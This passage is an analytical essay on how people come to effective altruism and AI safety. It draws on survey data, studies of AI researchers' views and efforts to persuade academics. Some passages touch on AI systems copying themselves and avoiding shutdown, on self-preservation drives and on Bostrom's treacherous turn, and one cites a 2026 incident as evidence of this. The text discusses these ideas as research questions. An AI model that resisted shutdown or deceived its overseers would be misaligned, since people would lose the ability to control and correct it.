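Open Philanthropy's respondents wrote a paragraph or two about how they had come to their work. Rose sorted the answers by the source of each person's first contact with effective altruism or anything close to it, including rationality and Bostrom's ideas about extinction. That first contact could therefore have been HPMOR, *Superintelligence* or a charity for people in poor countries.

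Friends, partners and relatives were the most common source, at roughly 26%. Rose counted them only if they had played a large part. If a friend mentioned HPMOR and the respondent loved it, finished it and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose counted the novel as the source. Open Philanthropy also counted every case in which another person had been involved at all, which came to 36% (79 of 217). None of these people had introduced more than two of the respondents.

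A somewhat larger share of this group had started with LessWrong or HPMOR than of respondents to that year's EA Survey. This is to be expected, since more of the group were interested in AI, and it suggests that the EA Survey understates how much these two sources matter for AI safety.

At least 6% came by more than one route. They had found two of the sources separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later discovered that the two were connected. Rose hadn't asked about this, so he thought the real share was probably much higher.

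At first contact, respondents had a median age of 20 and a mean age of a little over 21, and 27% were 18 or younger.

### What they credited afterwards

Rose also asked what had helped people most since they were teenagers. Respondents first listed, without prompting, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do. About half the answers, such as an open mind, a supportive family or medical school, had no clear connection with effective altruism or related communities.

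They then rated 34 organisations, writers and meeting places from a list. Rose gave a source 1 point for each person it had slightly helped, 3 for each it had helped and 10 for each it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts for harm, so a source that helped one person a lot scored the same as one that slightly helped ten.

Of the total credit given to the 34 sources, organisations received 60–70%, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and online forums 10–20%. From the unprompted answers, Rose could also count individuals whom respondents had dealt with directly. On that measure, organisations received about 40%, individuals 30%, writing 15% and groups or forums 10%. The split between organisations and individuals depends partly on how Rose assigned credit. For example, when a respondent praised a career call with 80,000 Hours, Rose gave half the credit to the organisation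 and half to the adviser.

80,000 Hours, Bostrom's works and Yudkowsky's works were among the most influential sources on every measure Rose used. Local and university groups, Bostrom's institute, Peter Singer's works and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, were too. LessWrong and CFAR did as well as these on some measures and much worse on others. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten scores on each measure, to avoid embarrassing the sources that did badly.

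Rose asked respondents to credit Yudkowsky's essays to Yudkowsky and not to LessWrong, the site he founded, even if they had read them there. LessWrong would have done better if the two had been counted together. HPMOR presumably added to Yudkowsky's score and *Superintelligence* to Bostrom's, but neither book has a published score of its own.

The ranking also depended on how Rose asked the question. Local and university groups came first or equal first when people answered without prompting, but fourth or seventh when they chose from a list. Open Philanthropy came first or second with prompting, but 13th or 15th without. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, would see their names beside their answers, and some may have been saying only that they liked it. A difference of a few places between two sources therefore means little.

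### Who disliked the rationalist sources

Ten of the 34 sources had links to the rationalist community, and these divided people more than the rest. For each source, Rose calculated the share of positive views among respondents who felt either positively or negatively about it. This share was lower on average for the rationalist sources, though some still did very well, and one of the low scores could easily be chance because so few people had an opinion.

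Counting complaints alone would have given a different result. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, respondents most often named personal contacts (13.2%) and 80,000 Hours (9.6%) as negative influences. Those are also the most widely encountered influences, so more people could have had a bad experience with them. Rose's method largely avoids this problem, which makes the finding about rationalist sources more convincing.

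Those sources didn't necessarily do more harm than good, since respondents rarely reported actual harm. For all but a few sources, negative ratings made up less than a tenth of the points. Many respondents seem to have disliked a site or a workshop without thinking it had held them back. But the survey left out anyone whom these sources had put off completely.

### Ten years of the EA Survey

Since 2014, the EA Survey has included a question about how respondents first heard of effective altruism. That year, 39.1% of respondents named LessWrong, more than any other source. By 2024, LessWrong's share had fallen to single digits.

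The share who came through 80,000 Hours, by contrast, rose from 3–5% in the first two rounds to 15.8% in 2024. Among the people who had joined most recently, it was almost a quarter. Personal contact has stayed near the top throughout, with 16.3% in *EA Survey 2020*, 22.6% in *EA Survey 2022* and 17.9% in 2024, when it was still the largest single source.

Several things could explain LessWrong's apparently steep decline. Effective altruism grew and found other ways to reach people, so LessWrong's share would have fallen even if it had kept bringing in the same number of people. Early survey rounds may also have drawn unusually many respondents from the forum. People who now go straight from LessWrong into AI safety may not take the survey.

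A second question asked respondents what had been important in getting them involved. They could choose any number of answers, and the typical person chose three. The share choosing LessWrong fell from 44.1% in 2014 to around 20% in 2017 and has stayed there. LessWrong now introduces few people to effective altruism but still influences about one in five. The share choosing 80,000 Hours rose from about 20% to 59.2%. It accounted for only 15.8% of first contacts, so most of the people it helped to get involved had first heard of the movement elsewhere.

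In earlier rounds, about 60% of longtermists said they had previously prioritized another cause. Many of them probably discovered effective altruism through a friend or website that had little to do with extinction.

### How much the links distort the results

The EA Survey recruits through open links, so it may over-represent the audiences of the sites and groups that share them. In 2020, 22.6% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, 19.8% through the EA Forum and 15.2% through local groups, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*.

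In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came to the survey through a link from 80,000 Hours. When the analysts left them out, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. These figures imply that more than a third of the people who followed the link had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours.

The true share is probably somewhere between the two figures. The organisation's own publicity inflates the 15.8% figure, while the 11.5% figure leaves out many genuine effective altruists only because they read an 80,000 Hours newsletter. If the link made the people who followed it twice as likely to take part as everybody else, each of the 185 should count as half a person, which gives a share of about 14%.

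Without the people it referred, 80,000 Hours' share still grew, from about 8% in 2020 to 11.5% in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's growth is less clear. Its share of first contacts seemed to nearly double, from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024, but 14.6% of the 2024 respondents had come through a link on the blog, and without them its share was 4.6%. The 2022 figure would need the same correction to show whether the blog's influence grew.

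80,000 Hours may have peaked as a way into effective altruism in the 2024 figures, now that it concentrates on AI. Arden Koehler guessed that its contribution would fall at least slightly. One of the survey's analysts expected a drop of less than 30% by the next round, partly because about half the people it brought in had found it on their own, for example by searching for "ethical career". Critics replied that someone making the same search in two years may see page after page about AI and leave.

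### Who comes by which route

The routes bring in quite different people. The table shows the share of each group in 2024 that first heard of effective altruism through a given route. A dash means the analysts reported no statistically significant difference.

| First heard through | Women | Men | White | Other ethnicities | Less involved | Highly involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 25% | 15% | – | – | 16% | 20% |
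| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 14% | 13% | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Local or university group | 11% | 7% | 8% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3% | 10% | – | – | 12% | 5% |
| LessWrong | 4% | 8% | – | – | – | – |
| Podcast | 4% | 8% | 9% | 3% | – | – |
| GiveWell | 2% | 5% | 5% | 1% | – | – |

The survey had about 2.6 men for every woman, and men were the majority on every one of these routes. Leaving aside non-binary respondents, women made up about 39% of those who came through personal contact, 34% through 80,000 Hours, 15% through LessWrong and 12% through Astral Codex Ten.

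This fits the LessWrong census, which shows that the forum's readers are mostly men. Fewer women visit the site, so fewer can discover the argument there, but almost everyone has friends who could introduce them to it. Women were also less than half as likely as men to say that LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten had been important in getting them involved, so the gap between men and women persists after the first contact.

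80,000 Hours introduced 22% of respondents who were not White and 13% of those who were. It may help people outside the usual social circles, because someone looking for career advice doesn't need to know anyone in the movement or share its taste in blogs. White respondents were three times as likely as others to have started with a podcast.

People who joined recently are somewhat more varied than those who joined long ago, with a larger share of women and a smaller share of White people. The newer routes may be reaching a wider mix of people, but women may also have left the movement faster than men, which would make the older groups look more male today even if they had started with the same mix.

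The average age at which people got involved rose from about 25 among early joiners to about 28 among recent ones. These ages are higher than the age of first contact in Open Philanthropy's survey, partly because people can hear of an idea years before they act on it. In an earlier round, respondents who had got involved at about 20 were more committed than those who had joined younger or older.

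Respondents who lived in Britain, Ireland or a city with many effective altruists tended to be more deeply involved. The 2024 comparison of routes did not break the results down by country, so it is hard to tell whether people who take up this work in Lagos or São Paulo typically come by a different route from those in London.

The survey's definition of high involvement mentions going to an effective altruism conference, applying for career coaching and organising a meetup. A programmer who reads Astral Codex Ten and works full-time on AI safety but avoids conferences might well choose a lower category. So the table's involvement columns show that the blog's readers are less attached to effective altruism, but they aren't necessarily less useful to AI safety.

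### Friends and acquaintances

Of the respondents who named a personal contact in 2024 and gave details, 35% had heard from a friend and 17% from a relative or partner. Another 13% named a particular person, usually someone well known in the movement. Many of these conversations led to one of the other routes, for example when a friend recommended 80,000 Hours, so the categories overlap.

The analysts also sorted about 1,200 answers by whether anyone had been trying to promote effective altruism. In 31% of cases someone had, through an advert, a talk or a student group. In another 24%, the person had found a book or website by effective altruists. The remaining 45% involved neither, and the analysts put ordinary conversations between friends in this group. They acknowledged that the boundaries were unclear, since a friend who brings up effective altruism may be trying to recruit someone.

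About 61% of highly involved respondents said personal contact had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the others. Some of this difference must be reverse causation, because people who organise meetups and go to conferences are bound to make friends there. In 2019, when respondents said how many people in the movement they could turn to, the most common answer was none, but 61% of the most committed had more than ten.

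Making new contacts may be getting harder. In 2020, 12% of respondents said that none of the listed sources had led to a valuable new connection. By 2024 it was 31%. The organisers had changed the question in between, so part of the increase may not be real. Any real increase would be bad for a movement that depends so much on people knowing each other, and worst for newcomers who have no friends in it.

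### University groups

Classes are a common way to hear of effective altruism, but few people join the movement through them. In a survey of American students in general, education was the most common source among those who had heard of the movement. Yet courses account for only about 3% of first contacts in the EA Survey and 4% in Open Philanthropy's survey. Most students who hear of the idea in a philosophy class apparently go no further, whether because they dislike it or because they forget it.

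Groups that meet outside class keep more of the people they reach, or at least choose them better. About 8% of respondents in 2024 had first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group, up from 3% in 2015. Nearly a third said a group had been important in getting them involved.

Open Philanthropy's respondents mentioned 66 groups, but a few of these received much of the credit. University groups received 64% of the credit given to groups of all kinds, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%. When Rose gave more weight to the respondents whose careers he and his advisers considered most valuable, these shares increased to 76% and 53%.

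Open Philanthropy points out that the groups at these four universities were much older than some of the others, a few of which began only in 2016 or later. Oxford also had Bostrom's institute and the founders of 80,000 Hours nearby, which a new group at another university could not copy. Some respondents had founded or run the group they praised, so its main benefit to them was the experience of organising it.

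The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows that a strong group isn't essential. Rose named it as a university where groups might be able to achieve far more than they had, but its undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to end up among his respondents. An MIT student interested in computers could easily find LessWrong or *Superintelligence* without a club. MIT students may also be so well suited to technical work on AI that recruiting even a few of them has a large effect.

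### Podcasts

A route can open quickly and depend heavily on one person, as happened with podcasts. According to Rethink Priorities, 15.2% of the people who got involved in effective altruism in 2020 had first heard of it on a podcast. In 59% of the cases where people gave details, it was the podcast of Sam Harris, an American writer. Harris interviewed William MacAskill that year and publicly pledged to give part of his own income to charity.

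Podcasts have since become less important among new arrivals. Harris's show was still the source for half of the podcast listeners in the 2024 survey, but many of them had joined years before. In Open Philanthropy's survey, only 2% had started with a podcast, partly because Rose's respondents had mostly got involved before the surge. The subject of the interviews may matter too, since a listener who signs up to give to charity after hearing Harris would still have more to do before getting a job in AI safety.

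### Teenagers

Many of Open Philanthropy's respondents wished they had heard of these ideas earlier. On average, they said the best age to hear of them would have been about 16, four years before the typical first contact. Open Philanthropy reports that many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study at university. Three people thought it would have been best to hear at birth. Only five, about 3%, wished they had heard later.

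Rose acknowledged that people who have built a career on an idea tend to think they would always have liked it, but he still found the answers encouraging for work with schools. Survivorship bias is a bigger problem, since someone who heard about extinction at 15, became miserable and avoided the subject afterwards would not have been on his list.

A 2023 sample of 63 people in Britain, aged 15 to 18, shows how teenagers come across effective altruism. All had won places on courses for altruistic students and had already heard of the movement. The largest group, 22%, had first heard of it from the organisation that ran the courses. Another 14% had first heard of it through school lessons and clubs, and 11% through Non-Trivial, a rival programme for teenagers. LessWrong accounted for 3% and 80,000 Hours for 2%, which is one person.

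With only 63 people in the sample, the figures are imprecise, and a result of 11% is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 21%. The order is still informative, because the sources adults name most often hardly appear. This may be because teenagers have less reason to look up career advice, or because these teenagers had applied to a course and so would already know about courses. One-fifth gave no usable answer.

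The results also depend heavily on whether people may name more than one source. Only 5% of this sample had first heard of effective altruism from a friend, but 21% mentioned a friend somewhere in their answer. Quite a few had come across it in more than one way, and many had looked into it further after first hearing of it.

### What is known about AI safety itself

Surveys of people in AI safety have more often covered what they need next than how they arrived. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports, for example, that people in industry were more interested in jobs and internships, and academics in reading lists and project ideas. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announces a survey that did cover people's first exposure to AI safety. Its organisers wanted to compare this with people's later opinions. They expected about 100 replies and recruited through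 the EA Forum, an AI safety Facebook group and similar places. Such a sample would leave out most people who had come by newer or less social routes.

The closest thing to direct evidence concerns applicants to MATS, the fellowship for newcomers to AI safety. In one round, the main sources of applicants were, in order:

1. personal recommendations
2. posts on X
3. AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of introductory courses
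4. LessWrong
5. 80,000 Hours
6. AI safety student groups

Personal contact comes first here too, as in both of the big surveys. LessWrong ranks ahead of 80,000 Hours, the reverse of the order among effective altruists, which supports the idea that the forum matters more for AI than for effective altruism as a whole. Student groups come last. Only about 20% of the fellows in four recent rounds were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. That counts against the common belief that most people now enter the field through student clubs, though someone who applied at 27 could have been introduced by a club at 20.

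This ranking is very weak evidence because it comes from a brief online comment that gives no percentages or number of respondents, so first and sixth place could be far apart or nearly tied. It also covers only one round, and the fellowship has grown since then. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three rounds earlier.

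Applicants to MATS are not typical of the whole field either. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that about three-quarters of summer 2026 applicants were interested in experimental research and only a fifth in policy and strategy, though they could choose more than one area. Lawyers and officials who work on AI may have come by quite different routes, and most would have had no reason to apply.

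The list seems to show how people heard of the fellowship, which may have been years after they first heard the argument. Someone who read *Superintelligence* at 19, worked as a programmer for eight years and then saw MATS mentioned on X would appear only under X.

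## Why capable people never meet the argument, or meet it and move on

Surveys of people in AI safety leave out everyone who could do the work but does something else. Some have never heard the argument that AI threatens human survival, and some have heard only a weak version, perhaps from a film or a mocking headline. Others know the argument well and reject it, and some accept it but have stayed in their old work.

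### Why it matters which group is largest

A book about AI risk does little for someone who already accepts the argument but can't find a job in the field, and a job advertisement does little for someone who has never heard of the problem. The table uses invented numbers for two imaginary professions, each with 1,000 suitable people, to show how much this difference could matter.

| Group | What might help | Share who would then switch | Profession A | Profession B |
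|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard the argument | A good introduction | 2% | 14 of 700 | 2 of 100 |
| Heard a weak version | A better explanation | 3% | 6 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Know it well and reject it | New evidence | 2% | 1 of 50 | 6 of 300 |
| Accept it but stay where they are | A suitable job | 10% | 5 of 50 | 40 of 400 |

In profession A, introductions bring in more people than everything else combined, but in profession B they bring in two people, compared with 40 through jobs. A funder who mistook B for A would spend money on books and lectures that had almost no effect.

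The right remedy can also change over time. If all 700 people in profession A heard a good introduction and 14 switched, the other 686 would now know the argument. Suppose half of them accepted it. There would then be 393 people who accepted the argument but had not switched, and suitable jobs would bring in about 39 of them.

### Introductions that friends don't make

Personal contact is the most common way into effective altruism and, in at least one round, into MATS, so people with no friends in the field are less likely to hear the argument. Even those who do have such friends may never hear it from them. In 2022 a LessWrong user asked others who thought alignment was important why they didn't introduce it to the talented people they knew.

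Some people had tried to spread the argument. One raised it with physicists at every opportunity, but the only ones who then took steps towards alignment work were already involved with LessWrong or effective altruism. Of the rest, some found the argument too hypothetical. Others thought it worrying but preferred physics, or were already so gloomy about climate change that they didn't want to think about another disaster. The person who raised it suspected that some were just humouring a friend with an odd obsession.

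Another person knew olympiad contestants and brilliant students at MIT, but saw many of them only once or twice a year. Using that time to try to persuade them to switch careers felt unnatural and might have damaged the friendships. Most were already busy with doctorates, start-ups or jobs in finance. Those in finance seemed most willing to change careers, because they enjoyed the challenge of trading but hoped to do something more fulfilling later.

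These friends had chosen a direction only a few years earlier, and it was already hard to get them to consider another. This is why it matters that people typically first hear these ideas at about 20. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, met the same difficulty when he discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics. He reports in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) that bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were a long way from doing research and their plans could easily change. Doctoral students could follow the technical arguments, but many had committed themselves to a topic and saw no way to leave it without substantial risk.

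Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors. They had more status to lose by changing subject and had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. Results from larger samples are mixed. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that researchers with five years' experience or less rated the dangers higher in a big 2022 survey, but Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers that year, found that age made little difference.

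### What it costs to raise the subject

A former researcher at a large technology company wrote in the same LessWrong discussion that colleagues punished almost any mention of alignment that didn't bear on the team's current task. They found it distracting and rude, since it implied that a project they cared about was the wrong one. They also took the speaker for one of "those LessWrong people", whose politics they thought they knew. The researcher admitted that the reactions had been subtler than this account made them sound.

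Raising the subject has probably become easier since then. In 2022 Hobbhahn already thought such conversations had become much easier over about three years, because AI had improved enough for people to picture the danger and some respected academics now took it seriously.

Aaronson, the theoretical computer scientist who later joined the rationalists, is unusually frank about how concern for his reputation affected him. In *OpenAI!*, his June 2022 announcement that he would work at OpenAI for a year, he recalls that he had known of Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005. He avoided the subject until he could point to systems such as GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, if anyone criticised him for taking it seriously.

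Aaronson defends the delay. He can think of almost no research programme that succeeded over decades against mainstream scientific opposition, so he thinks the best time to join a fringe subject is when one can see how it might become respectable. Someone less cautious would also have accepted many dubious worries. He admits this reasoning may be self-serving. It also depends on other people being less cautious, because a fringe subject won't become respectable if every good scientist waits for it to do so.

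### Texts written for other readers

The Sequences, HPMOR and *Superintelligence* all take a long time to read, and specialists who look into the subject usually prefer the kind of writing specialists read. Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even ones no journal had reviewed.

Gates and Collin Burns tested this preference more directly. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (Gates and Burns, 2022), they showed eight essays and talks to 28 authors of papers from leading conferences on machine learning (ML). The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The order, from best to worst, was:

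1. Jacob Steinhardt's essays *More Is Different for AI*
2. Gates's own talk about what AI researchers think
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to take an interest in safety
4. John Schulman's *Frequent arguments about alignment*
5. Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard
8. Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI

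Gates points out that effective altruists are fond of the bottom three. The researchers complained most often about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. They wanted evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. People who send a sceptical colleague the text that most convinced them may therefore be making a mistake.

With only 28 raters, small differences in the ranking mean little. The test also measured whether researchers liked a text, not whether it persuaded them. Several commenters noted that Steinhardt's opening essays barely mention alignment and make no claim about extinction, so a reader could enjoy them without meeting the argument.

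Another commenter suspected that researchers call the same idea deep or speculative depending on whether it comes from someone they respect or a stranger, and proposed showing the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably matters, but Gates's talk did well even though Gates is not an AI researcher, perhaps because it was about the views of people like the audience. The raters also knew who was running the study, and Gates had not yet paid them.

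Commenters disagreed about how to use the results. One suggested starting with points that researchers readily accept, since people who begin thinking about related questions may arrive at the case for existential risk on their own some months later. Another was alarmed, because choosing arguments for how convincing they are works equally well for false conclusions.

### Beyond English

Most of these works first appeared in English. Translation can matter a great deal, as it seems to have for HPMOR in Russia, but the 80,000 Hours career guide still had no mainland Chinese edition in early 2026.

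In a rough regional comparison from the 2022 survey, researchers who took their first degree in North America gave significantly higher probabilities that very advanced AI would turn out extremely badly than those who studied in Europe or Asia. Part of the reason may be that people who studied in North America are more likely to meet believers in the argument, since so much of the community lives in California. Language alone is a poor explanation, because the survey covered people who publish in English, and British universities count as European. Alternatively, researchers who studied in Europe or Asia may have heard the argument just as often and found it less convincing.

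Where people took their first degree is also only a rough guide to where they live now, as many who studied in Beijing or Delhi later work in the United States. Such a survey is unlikely to include researchers who read and publish only in Chinese. Whether they hear the argument may depend more on translators, local professors and the Chinese press than on LessWrong or 80,000 Hours.

### The weak version

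Of the AI researchers Gates interviewed in early 2022, about three-quarters had heard of AI safety but only about 40% had heard of AI alignment. Some of those who recognised "AI safety" probably had another meaning in mind, since Hobbhahn often met academics who thought it meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical software. Those uses are reasonable, but people who have come across only those don't know the argument about losing control of AI.

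Others know the conclusion but have supplied their own reasons for it. In a survey by Severin Field, one AI expert said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Bostrom would agree that this is a misconception, since his argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or to hate humans. People who reject the argument because machines have no feelings are responding to the version they know from films.

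Hobbhahn found that starting with extinction made people less likely to take him seriously. He compares their reaction to his own when he hears that nuclear power stations or fertiliser will end civilisation. He can't think of a detailed way for that to happen, so he doubts it. People were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a large AI model. Most still thought that deliberate misuse, such as a government spying on its citizens, was a much bigger danger than an AI system with the wrong goals. They usually found the second danger less outlandish after some discussion.

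Politics can also affect which version of the argument people will listen to. In a reply to Hobbhahn, an academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 colleagues said that those on the left often responded to talk of biased algorithms and unemployment, and libertarians to talk of censorship and military misuse. The academic found conservatives surprisingly open to talk of extinction, perhaps because they already saw civilisation as fragile.

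### What AI researchers worry about most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the results from 3,718 open-ended answers, which the team sorted by hand.

| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
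| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

At most about 7% of researchers gave a main worry that fell under either of the last two headings. Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. The survey supports that well, because it is much larger than the other studies of researchers' views and did not prompt respondents to think about extinction.

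But someone can take a danger seriously without it being their main worry. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, and is sure that AI is already spreading false news, can honestly name misinformation as their main worry. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. UCL's figures also can't distinguish people who have never heard the argument from people who know it but worry more about something else.

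Researchers who ask experts for probabilities get more alarming answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about 24 risks. On average, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is far short of extinction. A newspaper could cite UCL's survey to report that AI experts are calm, or MIT's to report that they are frightened, but readers of either story would learn little about how many experts accept the argument that AI threatens human survival.

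### Not knowing the term

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most detailed study of what AI experts know about the argument. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

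About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Someone may want a few colleagues to study the danger and still find most talk of it exaggerated. The 78% therefore includes many people whom Yudkowsky would call sceptics.

Far fewer, only 21%, knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that only this group had heard of it, but in the detailed results another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard it or had heard it and knew nothing more. Field doesn't say how many of that 63% had never heard it. Many more, 47%, knew the term "AI alignment problem" well or fairly well.

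People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with its premises.

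That is possible, but the study only weakly supports it. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Part of this link must come from the safety researchers in the sample, who learn these terms at work and chose the work because they were worried. People in other jobs may also have read more because they were already worried.

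People can know an idea without knowing its name. Field also included terms from ordinary machine learning, and 43% of the experts had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or knew only the name. It means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data, which many of them presumably do every week. An engineer may likewise have thought carefully about whether an AI would resist being switched off without knowing the philosophers' term for it. About half the respondents expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, far more than the 21% who knew that term well.

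Field also tested whether reading would change the experts' minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Russell that respondents found the most convincing. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

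If ignorance were the main obstacle, one might expect a good explanation to do more than that. But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people got far enough in the survey to answer again, about 22 for each passage, and they had read for only a few minutes. People who answer a long survey on AI risk have probably also made up their minds already.

### Knowing the argument and rejecting it

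Some sceptics, including Garfinkel and Thorstad, clearly know the argument. A project in April and May 2023 examined what happens when informed people on each side spend weeks on the question together.

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

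The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics don't seem to have caused much of the drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI.

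Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups also thought AI would probably become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important intellectual tasks. But the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median forecast for this was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

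The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable machine. The worried participants had in mind what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a cleverer species arrived. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics thought such arguments were a poor way to predict the future and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

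One of the most useful tests the participants found was whether an independent evaluator would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023.

Eighty hours is far longer than most people will spend on the subject, so better introductions would not have won these sceptics over. The project can't show how common such people are, since Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed. Nor does it show who is right, because superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

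"Sceptic" can also be misleading. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, not far below the other group's 40%. Several found their own estimates for this century worryingly high, and one said that people like them would consider a 1% risk high. Sceptics like these might well support stricter rules for AI companies, even if they would never take a job in AI safety.

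Many researchers who reject the argument after a single conversation have reasons too. Gates's interviewees said, for example, that companies would test their systems and fix any faults before releasing them, or that engineers wouldn't give a machine a goal that made it resist being switched off. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an answer to the first objection, and the problem of unintended goals to the second. A sceptic may know both answers and still think good engineering will be enough.

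### Agreeing and staying put

Hobbhahn at first tried to persuade academics to work on AI safety. He found that even those who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem and knew how they could contribute rarely did anything different. He now explains why some people work on it, mentions a few options close to the listener's own research, and hopes for the best.

Hobbhahn doesn't blame them. A doctoral student needs publications to get the next job, and reviewers in 2022 might not have taken work on AI safety seriously. Students therefore often preferred to make their existing topic sound like safety research, and Hobbhahn admits he did the same. Some of their work was relevant to safety. He learned from these conversations that academics had already done a lot of work on making AI systems reliable and understanding how they function, and that people in AI safety were sometimes reinventing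 it.

Academics who agree with the argument but stay in their own fields can still be useful, because they review papers, teach students and advise on grants. Hobbhahn came to think it mattered a good deal whether people in these roles saw AI safety as a reasonable subject or as science fiction paid for by billionaires.

In Gates's interviews, 13 of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The others tended to say they had different priorities or the wrong skills. Many interviewees assumed that governments, companies or somebody else were handling the problem.

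*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* also reports that Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or roughly a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. Yet none of them had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. What people say they plan to do just after hearing about a catastrophe may be a poor guide to what they will do.

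The 97 interviews took about 80 hours in all, or less than seven hours for each person who did something new. That figure may overstate how well the interviews worked, because the researchers were reporting on themselves to a friendly interviewer, and a new action could be as small as reading a paper. There was also no comparison group, and AI was improving quickly that year, so everyone had reasons to think about it anyway.

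Aaronson took about 17 years to go from hearing the argument to working on the problem. For part of that time he disagreed with the argument, and in 2008 he published a post called "The Singularity Is Far". He also objected that nobody could tell him what to do about a future superintelligence that people knew so little about, which would have kept him from working on the problem even if he had agreed.

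When readers of his blog asked what it would take to change his mind, he replied that he had a terrible record with work he took on because he felt he should, and that he needed a technical question that interested him and that he might be able to answer. Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Better AI, a body of mathematics to build on and a direct invitation made the difference, whereas another book about the danger probably would not have helped much.

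Some people stay out of AI safety because of the pay. One user in the LessWrong discussion said they knew a very talented engineer who would have moved to AI safety if it had paid as well as a big technology company. Others worried that high salaries would attract people who wanted to look as if they were doing important work, in a field where good work is hard to recognise.

Some people who want to help don't know what support is available. The charity AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021, and about half seem to have come from Robert Miles's audience. An organiser recalled that a substantial share, perhaps 20% to 70%, asked for help that already existed.

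### Who is well suited?

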